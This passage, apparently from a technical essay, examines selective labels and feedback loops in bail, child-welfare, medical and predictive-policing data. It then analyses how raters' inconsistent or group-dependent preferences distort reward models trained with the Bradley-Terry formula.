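If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there is no overlap, so neither contraction nor reweighting can help. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that we should expect this when experts decide by predicting the outcome, because the cases they find easiest will never have a label. A model has to extrapolate to these cases from harder ones, so it may make mistakes that no expert would make.

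Their remedy uses the experts' agreement as a label. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for everyone. If this model gives a case less than, say, a 5% chance of getting an outcome label, they add the case to the training data with the outcome the experts evidently expected. They then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using data on 47,305 children. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and the model predicted whether the authorities would place the child outside the home within two years. Adding the workers' decisions did not change overall accuracy, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed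 many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the workers' decisions fixed most of the problem. Testing only on investigated calls would not have revealed the failure.

The remedy assumes that experts who agree are right. If they share a prejudice, the remedy turns that prejudice into a training label. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a later version of the method performed best in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. Experts can also agree for reasons other than a shared prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that New Hampshire may deny bail to people arrested for murder. A judge who follows such a rule has not predicted whether the defendant would come to court, so the detention is poor evidence that the defendant would have stayed away.

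### Five ways to treat the same bail records

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling detained defendants in data on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. When judges denied bail, only 0.01% of defendants failed to appear in court, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. The researchers treated these defendants' outcomes as unknown. They did the same when a defendant had not paid bail in full, because 99.3% of these defendants appeared, typically from jail. People who cannot pay bail make up about a third of those held before trial in the United States.

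The table lists the five treatments and the failure rate each would give for the 1,000 defendants in the example, whose true rate is 30%.

| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label, "appeared" | All would have appeared if released | 10% |
| Label them all "failed to appear" | None would have appeared | 50% |
| Leave them out | Judges detained people at random | 16.7% |
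| Leave them out and reweight the others | The file contains everything that influenced both release and appearance | 16.7% |
| Fill in outcomes from similar released defendants | People who look similar on file behave similarly | 16.7% |

The last figure assumes that each detained defendant would have had the average outcome of similar defendants who were released. All five treatments miss the true rate because the judge used information that is not in the file.

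Steging and Zbiegień trained three common types of model with each treatment. The choice of treatment changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. It also changed which facts the models relied on. Only nine features were among the 15 most important under all five treatments. Reweighting, however, gave almost the same predictions as leaving the detained defendants out. The selection may still have biased the predictions, because reweighting cannot correct for facts missing from the dataset, and Pennsylvania judges typically see reports with far more information than the dataset holds.

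The study cannot show which treatment is best. On released defendants, all of the models were weak, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Nobody can score them properly on detained defendants, whose true outcomes are unknown. The researchers suggest using the first two treatments as lower and upper limits, to see how much a conclusion depends on those unknown outcomes.

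### Selection that differs by group

Selection can also make groups that behave identically look different. Suppose a second group of 1,000 defendants has the same mix of risks as the first, but its judge releases everyone. Its recorded failure rate is 30%, against 16.7% for the first group, so a model that compared the two would rate the second group as nearly twice as risky. Stricter detention can therefore make a group look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of heavier policing.

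In medicine, the direction of the bias depends on how datasets record untested patients. They often record them as healthy, which is wrong for those who are sick. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call the problem "disparate censorship" when testing rates also differ by group. They cite evidence that doctors test women too rarely for heart disease. The group that doctors test less then looks healthier than it is, much as a lightly policed group looks more law-abiding.

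One solution is to train only on tested patients. This gives the right answer on average if testing depends only on recorded facts, but it discards much of the data and leaves few examples of the kinds of patients doctors rarely test. Reweighting has a related weakness. A tested patient who had a 1% chance of being tested counts as a hundred patients, so a few such patients can dominate the result.

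Chang and Wiens instead use an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between filling in missing labels and retraining on them. They first train one model on tested patients to estimate the chance of illness, ŷ, and another on everyone to estimate the chance of being tested, t̂, which may depend on the patient's group. The first step of each round keeps the test results and gives every untested patient a provisional label, Q, equal to the current estimate of illness. The second step retrains the illness model to minimise

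L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷt̂)

Here ỹ is the recorded label, which is 0 for every untested patient, and L is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The first term keeps the estimate close to the provisional label. The second term lowers the estimate for an untested patient, and lowers it more if the patient was more likely to be tested. If the model could set each patient's estimate freely, one round would lower a provisional 20% to about 17% for a patient with an 80% chance of being tested, and to about 19% for one with a 40% chance. This raises the undertested group's estimates relative to those of other patients. If t̂ is zero, there is no adjustment, because nothing can be learned from the data without overlap.

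On simulated data and on a partly simulated task of detecting sepsis in hospital records, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without ranking patients less accurately. It is designed to rank patients well, so its estimates should not be read as exact probabilities. It assumes that group membership affects testing but does not directly affect illness, and that doctors do not act on unrecorded signs of illness.

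### When predictions decide what police record next

If a model learns to recommend fewer tests for women, fewer of their illnesses will be recorded, and the next model will learn from those records. The best-known studies of such feedback loops concern predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. They gave it drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on surveys and the census. Recorded drug arrests differed 200-fold between parts of the city, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately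 to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then simulated the extra crimes those officers would find and fed them back into the algorithm. Its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same places.

The study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) notes, did not use predictions that PredPol had made for any police force. The company replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Oakland results therefore show what the algorithm would do with drug-crime records, not the effect of the product as sold.

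Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why the loop occurs. In their model, one officer patrols two areas, and an urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area matching its colour and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

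Suppose a visit to A reveals a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A fair division would send the officer to A on 10 of every 21 days, or 47.6%. But even if the urn starts with this mixture, only 45.2% of the new balls will be for A, because B has more visits and more crime per visit. As the share of A balls falls, the officer visits A less often, which reduces the share further. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually goes only to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles on a random division that depends on its initial contents, so the police never learn that the areas are the same.

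Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, since people can call the police from an area that has no patrol. In a simulation based on two Oakland neighbourhoods, the one with more crime should have received 56.7% of the police. It received 100% when only the crimes that officers discovered were counted. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the formula in the paper gives about 60%.

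The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes police discover. If the software sends police to one area on 90% of days and to another on 10%, it should ignore 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. Each area then contributes data in proportion to its crime. This is a form of inverse probability weighting, and it works here because the software chose the probability of each visit, so no hidden judgement influenced the selection. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input this way, its simulated patrols varied around the correct division, with a good deal of noise.

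The correction removes the effect of where police go, but not of what they notice there. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to actual crime. They acknowledge that their solution may not work if the records also contain errors that vary by group.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

Predictions can also change the people they are about. A bank's refusal may hurt an applicant's finances, for example, or applicants may adapt to the bank's criteria. Research on "performative prediction" studies what happens when a developer deploys a model, waits for the population to respond, and retrains on the new data. If the population reacts only mildly to changes in the model, repeated retraining leads to a stable model, one that best fits the population that results from deploying it. The standard proof relies on the developer seeing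 everyone's outcome.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can fail completely without that assumption, even if nobody reacts to the model. In their counterexample, 90% of the population has feature x = −1, the other 10% has x = 1, and everyone has a positive outcome. In lending, this would mean that every applicant would repay. The score is θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the bank accepts applicants who score at least 0. With full data, the best available value is θ = 0, and the bank accepts everyone. But if the bank starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the 10% with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ up to B, as far as possible from the best value. The model's predictions then match the bank's records perfectly, because the records don't include the rejected applicants, who would also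 have repaid.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. For each rejected applicant, the bank sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment, then trains the model to minimize a penalty at least as large as the worst case within those limits. It can derive the limits from similar applicants it accepted. For example, if the probability changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between applicants, and accepted applicants of a certain kind repay 40% of the time, then a rejected applicant one unit away must have a probability between 25% and 55%.

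In a lending simulation based on real credit score data, the average gap between the limits shrank to about 8 percentage points over 400 rounds. The cautious method came closer than any other method tested to the stable model that a bank with full information would reach. The others included ordinary retraining on accepted applicants and the method of Chang and Wiens.

The weak point is the figure of 0.15, which the bank was given in the main simulation. Results changed little when the figure was wrong by as much as half. But a bank with a strict cutoff cannot learn the figure from accepted applicants, because it sees no outcomes for anyone on the other side of the cutoff. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated the figure by accepting a small number of applicants at random, which restores some of the overlap that the cutoff had removed.

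## What does a rater's judgement measure, and how does it differ from a recorded outcome?

An arrest record can be wrong about whether a defendant committed a new offence, because the defendant either did or did not, even if nobody finds out. A rater who chooses between two responses is sometimes judging a fact too, such as whether a date is correct. But often the question is which response the rater likes better, and it is hard to see how that answer could be mistaken.

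Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) point out in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that data alone cannot show whether labels are biased, because the answer depends on the target, which somebody has to decide. Courts have mostly settled what their target is, but developers of reward models have at least three to choose from, and the same choice by a rater can be correct for one target and wrong for another.

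### Three possible targets

The simplest thing a rater's judgement can measure is the rater's own preference, which suits an assistant that adapts to one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories and chose the answer they would rather receive. Nobody else could correct their choices, and if two people choose differently, both labels can be right. The only possible errors are slips, such as clicking on the wrong response or misreading it.

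A developer with millions of users may instead want to know what users, or the public, prefer. Each choice is then like one answer in an opinion poll. Raters who disagree with the majority have not made a mistake, but the results can be misleading if the raters are unrepresentative. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not fix this sampling fault. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including British and American samples matched to census data. They gave participants no guidelines on what a good response is.

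The third target is whether a response meets an independent standard, such as truth or safety. The analogy with arrests is closest here, because raters, like police, are trying to detect something that exists whether or not they notice it. Even a sincere and careful rater can be wrong, and one group can be wrong more often than another.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds another target, the developer's own preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". It tested applicants on how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Frequent disagreement with the researchers would therefore have counted against a rater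 at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

Coyne also describes an arrangement in which raters would represent the public and have some authority to decide how a model behaves, like a small legislature, rather than only supplying evidence of what the public wants. An unrepresentative set of raters would then be unfair as well as inaccurate.

### A disagreement about a fact and a disagreement about tone

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. Response A gives the usual limit of 4 grams. Response B is identical except that it gives 6 grams. In one group of raters, 80% choose A, but in a second group, where many people believe the wrong figure, only 40% do.

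In the second dispute, response C replaces B and gives the correct limit in a neutral tone. Again 80% of the first group and 40% of the second choose A, this time because the first group likes cheerfulness and the second mostly does not. The recorded percentages are the same as before, so they do not show which labels are errors, and a reward model trained on either group alone would learn the same reward gap in both disputes (1.39 for the first group and −0.41 for the second).

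| Target | Errors in the dispute about the dose | Errors in the dispute about tone |
|---|---|---|
| This rater's preference | Slips only | Slips only |
| The users' preferences | Slips, and any mismatch between raters and users | Slips, and any mismatch between raters and users |
| An independent standard | 20% of the first group's choices and 60% of the second's | None, because no standard exists |
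| The developer's preferences | Every choice of the wrong dose | Every departure from the tone the developer wants |

The size of a sampling fault depends on who the users are. If the first group makes up 30% of users but half of the raters, 60% of raters will choose A, although only 52% of users would.

If the reward model is meant to rank responses by truth, the dispute about the dose resembles uneven policing but can distort the ranking more. Police who miss offences at random within a neighbourhood don't change the ranking there. The second group of raters chooses the wrong dose more often than the right one, so a reward model trained on that group's choices would rank the response with the wrong dose higher.

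Coyne would use the raters' judgements as evidence about the dose and mostly leave tone to the developer. Other cases are harder to classify. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a fact, but whether a model should name the winner or decline to answer is a political question, which Coyne would put to a representative set of raters.

Raters can also seem to disagree about a fact when they interpret the question differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One rater may accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Treating either date as the only correct answer would count a reasonable reading as an error.

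### How judgements differ from arrests

A rater's choice is an opinion rather than an event such as an arrest. Guerdan and colleagues likewise distinguish future events, people's subjective annotations and factual information as three kinds of prediction target. Like an arrest record, a rater's choice can be accurate in itself, as a record of what the rater thinks, and still be a poor guide to whether the response is true.

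A developer can also ask a rater the same question again, whereas an arrest happens only once. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

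Random flips alone could explain the overall figure if they affected 20% of choices in each session, because a rater's two choices agree when both are correct or both are flipped (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). But some participants may have changed their minds, or decided the second time that the responses were equally good, and repeating the comparison can't distinguish these causes from random flips. Repetition also can't detect an error that a rater makes both times, such as believing that the wrong dose is right.

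Developers choose the prompts, the wording of the question and the options in a rating task, whereas nobody designs policing to produce training data. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive tasks, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive tasks, in which they apply one view set out in the guidelines. Disagreement between raters is expected in a descriptive task but suggests an error in a prescriptive one.

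Developers can also cause label bias through the question they ask raters. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky call it a "construct gap" when the recorded label measures something other than the target, as medical costs do for medical need. A developer who wants true answers but asks raters which response they prefer creates such a gap, however carefully the raters work. Asking which response is true removes the gap, but if one group of raters knows less about the subject, the labels still contain "human labelling bias", errors in people's judgements that systematically disadvantage a group.

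A developer can know who made each comparison, whereas nobody knows which officer would have detected an unrecorded offence. The developer can also give several raters the same item and see which of them disagree. In PRISM, every rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a participant profile. Outsiders can rarely check commercial models this way. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

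### Do raters have a preference to report?

Asking again and tracking raters are useful only if raters have an opinion to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often they don't. They say researchers have worked hard on how to combine raters' preferences but have rarely asked whether the answers are preferences. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences.

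They describe three ways an answer can fail to do so. The first is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered nearly at random when asked the same political question at different times.

The second is a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

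*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found further evidence that raters' preferences are weakly held. Fifty raters chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per rater, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Raters failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected response in detail. This suggests that many raters had no firm reason for their choice. It does not show that the labels were wrong, because the original choices were recorded before the swaps and the explanation page did not show the two responses side by side.

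The third failure occurs when groups of raters interpret a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Their ratings then measure different things under the same name, which psychologists call a failure of measurement invariance. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement, a tradition named after the statistician Georg Rasch, which requires a questionnaire to work the same way for everyone who answers it.

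Asking raters the same question again does not reveal whether they interpret it differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Broad agreement that helpfulness matters does not reveal this either, because people can give it the same importance score while meaning different things by the word. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to score the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, helpfulness, factuality and fluency averaged between 86 and 89. Participants agreed much less about whether a model should share their values, which averaged 54 with a wide spread.

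Vague instructions add to the problem. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that such wording leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

Experts disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among its experts to their different frameworks and norms. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. Agreement was higher where facts are easier to check, but still only moderate.

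### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, whose participants rated responses with a slider from 1 to 100. The other came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset consists of the A-or-B choices usually used to train reward models.

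Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that may have been justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and a rater may have had good reason to score the responses in the other 71 differently. The result also depends on which pairs are included. In a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent.

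The PluriHarms pairs came from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of those seven, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed in the direction the researchers expected.

The three remaining pairs of prompts are a better test because each pair made the same request in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In 7.9% of ratings of the four unequal pairs, the less harmful prompt scored at least 15 points higher than the more harmful one.

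The researchers examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical to find out why people contradict themselves. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts, such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, which they attributed to a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

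The sample of 44 cases is small, and the categories depend on the researchers' interpretation. They treated a contradictory rating as a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference behind it, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that category. The scores may also have changed because PRISM participants saw up to four responses at once when they opened a conversation. A greeting might have scored 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a broken one. Because the researchers examined only contradictory ratings, the sample cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

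### Would removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half, so inconsistency does not look like random noise that cancels out.

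The 13 points are the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves, though the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between their averages, so removing the inconsistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt scored above 50. On 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters. Panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 prompts. The paper reports that filtering flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, which seems to be the sum of these two counts (28 of 150).

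It is also unclear whether consistent raters are better raters. Someone who rates by topic alone, treating any mention of self-harm as dangerous, would have a very low inconsistency ratio. Someone who weighs the details of each request could have a higher one, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and serious prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

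Raters' age, education, income, politics, religion and scores on psychological measures explained little or none of the inconsistency in their answers, so developers could not find inconsistent raters by screening for these traits. The result also gives no sign that inconsistent answers are concentrated in one group. Error could still depend on group, because a group can be consistently wrong.

### Can better noise models solve the problem?

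Some researchers think existing statistical tools can handle these problems, for example by extending the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability parameter for each rater or a difficulty parameter for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such a model would treat different problems as different amounts of the same noise. A non-attitude contains no information about values and should be discarded. A constructed preference contains some, as long as the wording stays the same. If raters read "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question. *Rating the Raters* describes a similar principle in Rasch measurement, where researchers keep the model fixed and require the data to fit it.

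For comparisons, this reply is only partly convincing. Raters with no opinion who choose at random will pick each response half the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns 50% into a reward gap of zero, which is sensible if no rater has a preference. If other raters do have one, the random choices shrink the gap but do not reverse it.

The formula fails when people without an opinion share a bias toward the same option. Wu recalls an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those choices would learn a reward gap of nearly 1.39 between identical products. Shuffling the order would solve that problem, but it would not remove the effect of a response's length or flattery, because these are part of the response.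 Correcting for them in a noise model would require some evidence of how much they sway raters.

Inattention could be a simpler explanation for some of the contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues respond that they persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They argue that checks are affordable because repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of rating. They concede that the effect on finished models is still unknown.

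### Is disagreement an error or legitimate diversity?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that disagreement among raters in preference data reflects the diversity of human values, not annotation errors. On this view, developers should recruit raters who reflect the population and preserve their disagreement in the reward model.

Chua and colleagues tested whether choosing a single best response hides acceptable alternatives. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on topics where culture, religion or region might matter. Each prompt had three responses. Three people judged each response as acceptable or not, and could accept any number of them. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three responses had majority support.

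That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of legitimate diversity, since some reflect coherent local or cultural views. Besides, a reward model can give two acceptable responses similar scores instead of picking one winner.

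There is also a practical argument for removing disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, mixing comparisons with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn irrelevant cues such as formatting. One possible reason is that formatting can be the only pattern left that predicts raters' choices when their views on content conflict. This is a good reason not to train one score on conflicting preferences, but it does not show that either side was wrong.

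Methods that treat the consensus as correct can discard valid labels from minorities, while methods that preserve all disagreement also preserve mistakes. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to remove individual mistakes while keeping systematic differences between groups. That would be useful for the dispute about tone, but it could preserve the error the developer needs to remove in the dispute about the dose, because the second group's mistake is systematic.

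Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a reward model should represent real differences in values, but they say a developer should first check that a disagreement reflects such a difference. If one group wants emotional support and another wants information, the developer could train the model to serve each group differently. If the groups want the same things but interpret "helpful" differently, asking raters a clearer question should remove most of the disagreement.

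## When does a difference between groups of raters become an error in the learned reward?

A difference between groups of raters makes the learned reward wrong only if it changes the gap in reward between two responses and that change is not part of what the reward is meant to measure. Some differences cancel out when a rater compares two responses. Others shrink the gap without changing which response gets the higher reward, and some reverse the order.

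### What cancels within a comparison

Suppose a lenient rater would give two responses 8 and 6 points out of 10, and a harsh rater would give them 5 and 3. If a developer collects scores, the harsh rater may score the better response and the lenient rater the worse one. The worse response then gets 6 points and the better one only 5. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same rater judges both responses, and either rater would prefer the first.

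The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result. Let h be a rater's general harshness and g(x) any shift that depends only on the prompt. Both appear in the rater's impression of each response, so they drop out of the difference:

[r(x,y) + h + g(x)] − [r(x,y′) + h + g(x)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′)

Neighbourhood bias in arrest records does not cancel out, because a court compares defendants from different neighbourhoods. In human feedback, a level shift cancels out if it depends on the prompt, but not if it depends on the response. Suppose raters take one point of reward off every response to a prompt written in a regional dialect. Both responses to that prompt lose the point, so the gap between them stays the same. Now suppose raters instead take a point off responses that are themselves in dialect. A dialect response that is really better than a standard English one by 0.5 now trails it by 0.5,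 and raters choose the standard one 62% of the time. These results follow from the formula alone, and the cancellation assumes that the shift is the same size for both responses.

Uneven policing, however, multiplies risks instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The nearest equivalent is a rater who notices only half of any difference in quality. A gap of 1.39 would shrink to 0.69, and an 80% preference for the better response would fall to 67%, but the rater would still usually choose it.

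Rater bias only partly cancels in comparisons of the reference letters for job applicants. Both letters are about the same applicant, so a general dislike of that applicant cancels. But if raters give less credit for strong praise when the applicant belongs to a certain group, the gap between a strong letter and a weak one shrinks. If they find strong praise of such applicants implausible, they may prefer the weak letter.

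Cancellation also has a drawback, because comparisons do not determine the general level of scores for each prompt. A developer who discards all responses below a fixed score could therefore reject more answers to one group's prompts than to another's, even if raters treated both groups alike.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer one response, but raters record a share ε of all choices backwards, whatever the responses contain. The recorded share is then:

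(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

For a response that 80% of raters really prefer, the effect is:

| Share of choices flipped | Recorded preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better response keeps the higher reward as long as raters flip fewer than half of their choices. But flips can still disadvantage a group, even when raters favour no particular kind of answer. Suppose raters flip 10% of choices on one group's prompts and 30% on another's, perhaps because they know less about the second group's topics. The model then learns a reward gap for the second group that is less than half the size of the first group's. A developer would also need four to five times as many comparisons to distinguish the second group's 62% preference from a coin toss as to distinguish the first group's 74% preference.

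Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that a fixed flip rate is unrealistic because the chance of a mistake depends on what the rater has to read; long responses, for instance, are more tiring to compare. They therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison, using the length of the responses, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model scores them.

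### Directional bias

Flips can also be more common in one direction. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, use a version of the formula with two rates:

recorded share = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p)

Suppose that, after careful reading, a share p = 45% of raters would prefer a long response to a short one. Of these raters, 10% choose the short response by mistake (ε₀), while 30% of the other raters choose the long one by mistake (ε₁). The long response then wins 57% of the recorded comparisons. The reward gap should be 0.20 in favour of the short response, but the model learns a gap of 0.28 in favour of the long one.

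Risk scores can still rank people correctly when label errors are more common in one direction, as long as the error rates are the same for everyone. When raters compare two responses, the learned ranking depends on which response more than half of the recorded labels favor, and errors that are more common in one direction can change which response that is.

Groups with different tastes can produce a directional bias even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose two responses are equally good by an independent standard, but one uses bullet points. Seventy percent of raters like bullet points and choose that response 70% of the time. The other 30% dislike them just as strongly and choose it 30% of the time. Overall, raters choose the bulleted response 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, which makes its learned reward 0.32 higher.

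More data would not help. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a developer might attribute the 58% to chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about one point, and the model learns the preference for bullet points almost exactly.

If the target is the independent standard, the whole gap of 0.32 is an error. If the target is what users prefer, the gap is correct as long as users have the same mix of tastes as raters. If users were evenly divided, the correct gap would be zero, and the error would come from the choice of raters.

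Shuffling the order of the responses doesn't correct for a taste for bullet points. A majority vote of several raters reduces random flips, but it makes a shared taste look stronger. If five raters from the pool vote on each pair, the response with bullet points wins the majority vote for 65% of pairs, and the gap almost doubles to 0.61.

Shared circumstances might have a similar effect to shared tastes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes the still untested hypothesis that stressful working conditions push many raters' choices in the same direction. If this effect moved a preference from 50% to 53%, it would add 0.12 to the reward gap.

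### One ranking from raters who disagree

When there are more than two responses, the fitted rewards can rank them in an order that most raters reject. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the reward model's input omits something that affects raters' choices, such as who they are, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. Here, that is a response's average chance of being preferred to the other responses.

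Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every response its own score. At the point where the training loss is lowest, changing any one score slightly makes no difference to the loss. For each response y, this requires:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all z = average of P(y preferred to z) over all z

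The left side is the win rate the model predicts for y, and the right side is the win rate in the data, which is the Borda count. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Suppose a prompt has a blunt answer A, a diplomatic answer B and a vague answer C. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
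|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. No set of scores can match all three percentages, and the best-fitting scores put B above A because every rater prefers B to C.

Whether this is a mistake again depends on the target. It is a mistake if the developer wants the model to follow the majority. But 40% of raters put A last, and none put B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and note the classic criticism that it gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

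Raters can also gain from answering tactically under a Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who want A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first.

### The influence of the other responses

If raters had never seen the vague answer C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%, with a reward gap of 0.41. Adding C, which every rater considers worse than B, reverses the order of A and B. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with an example of five people ranking three colours.

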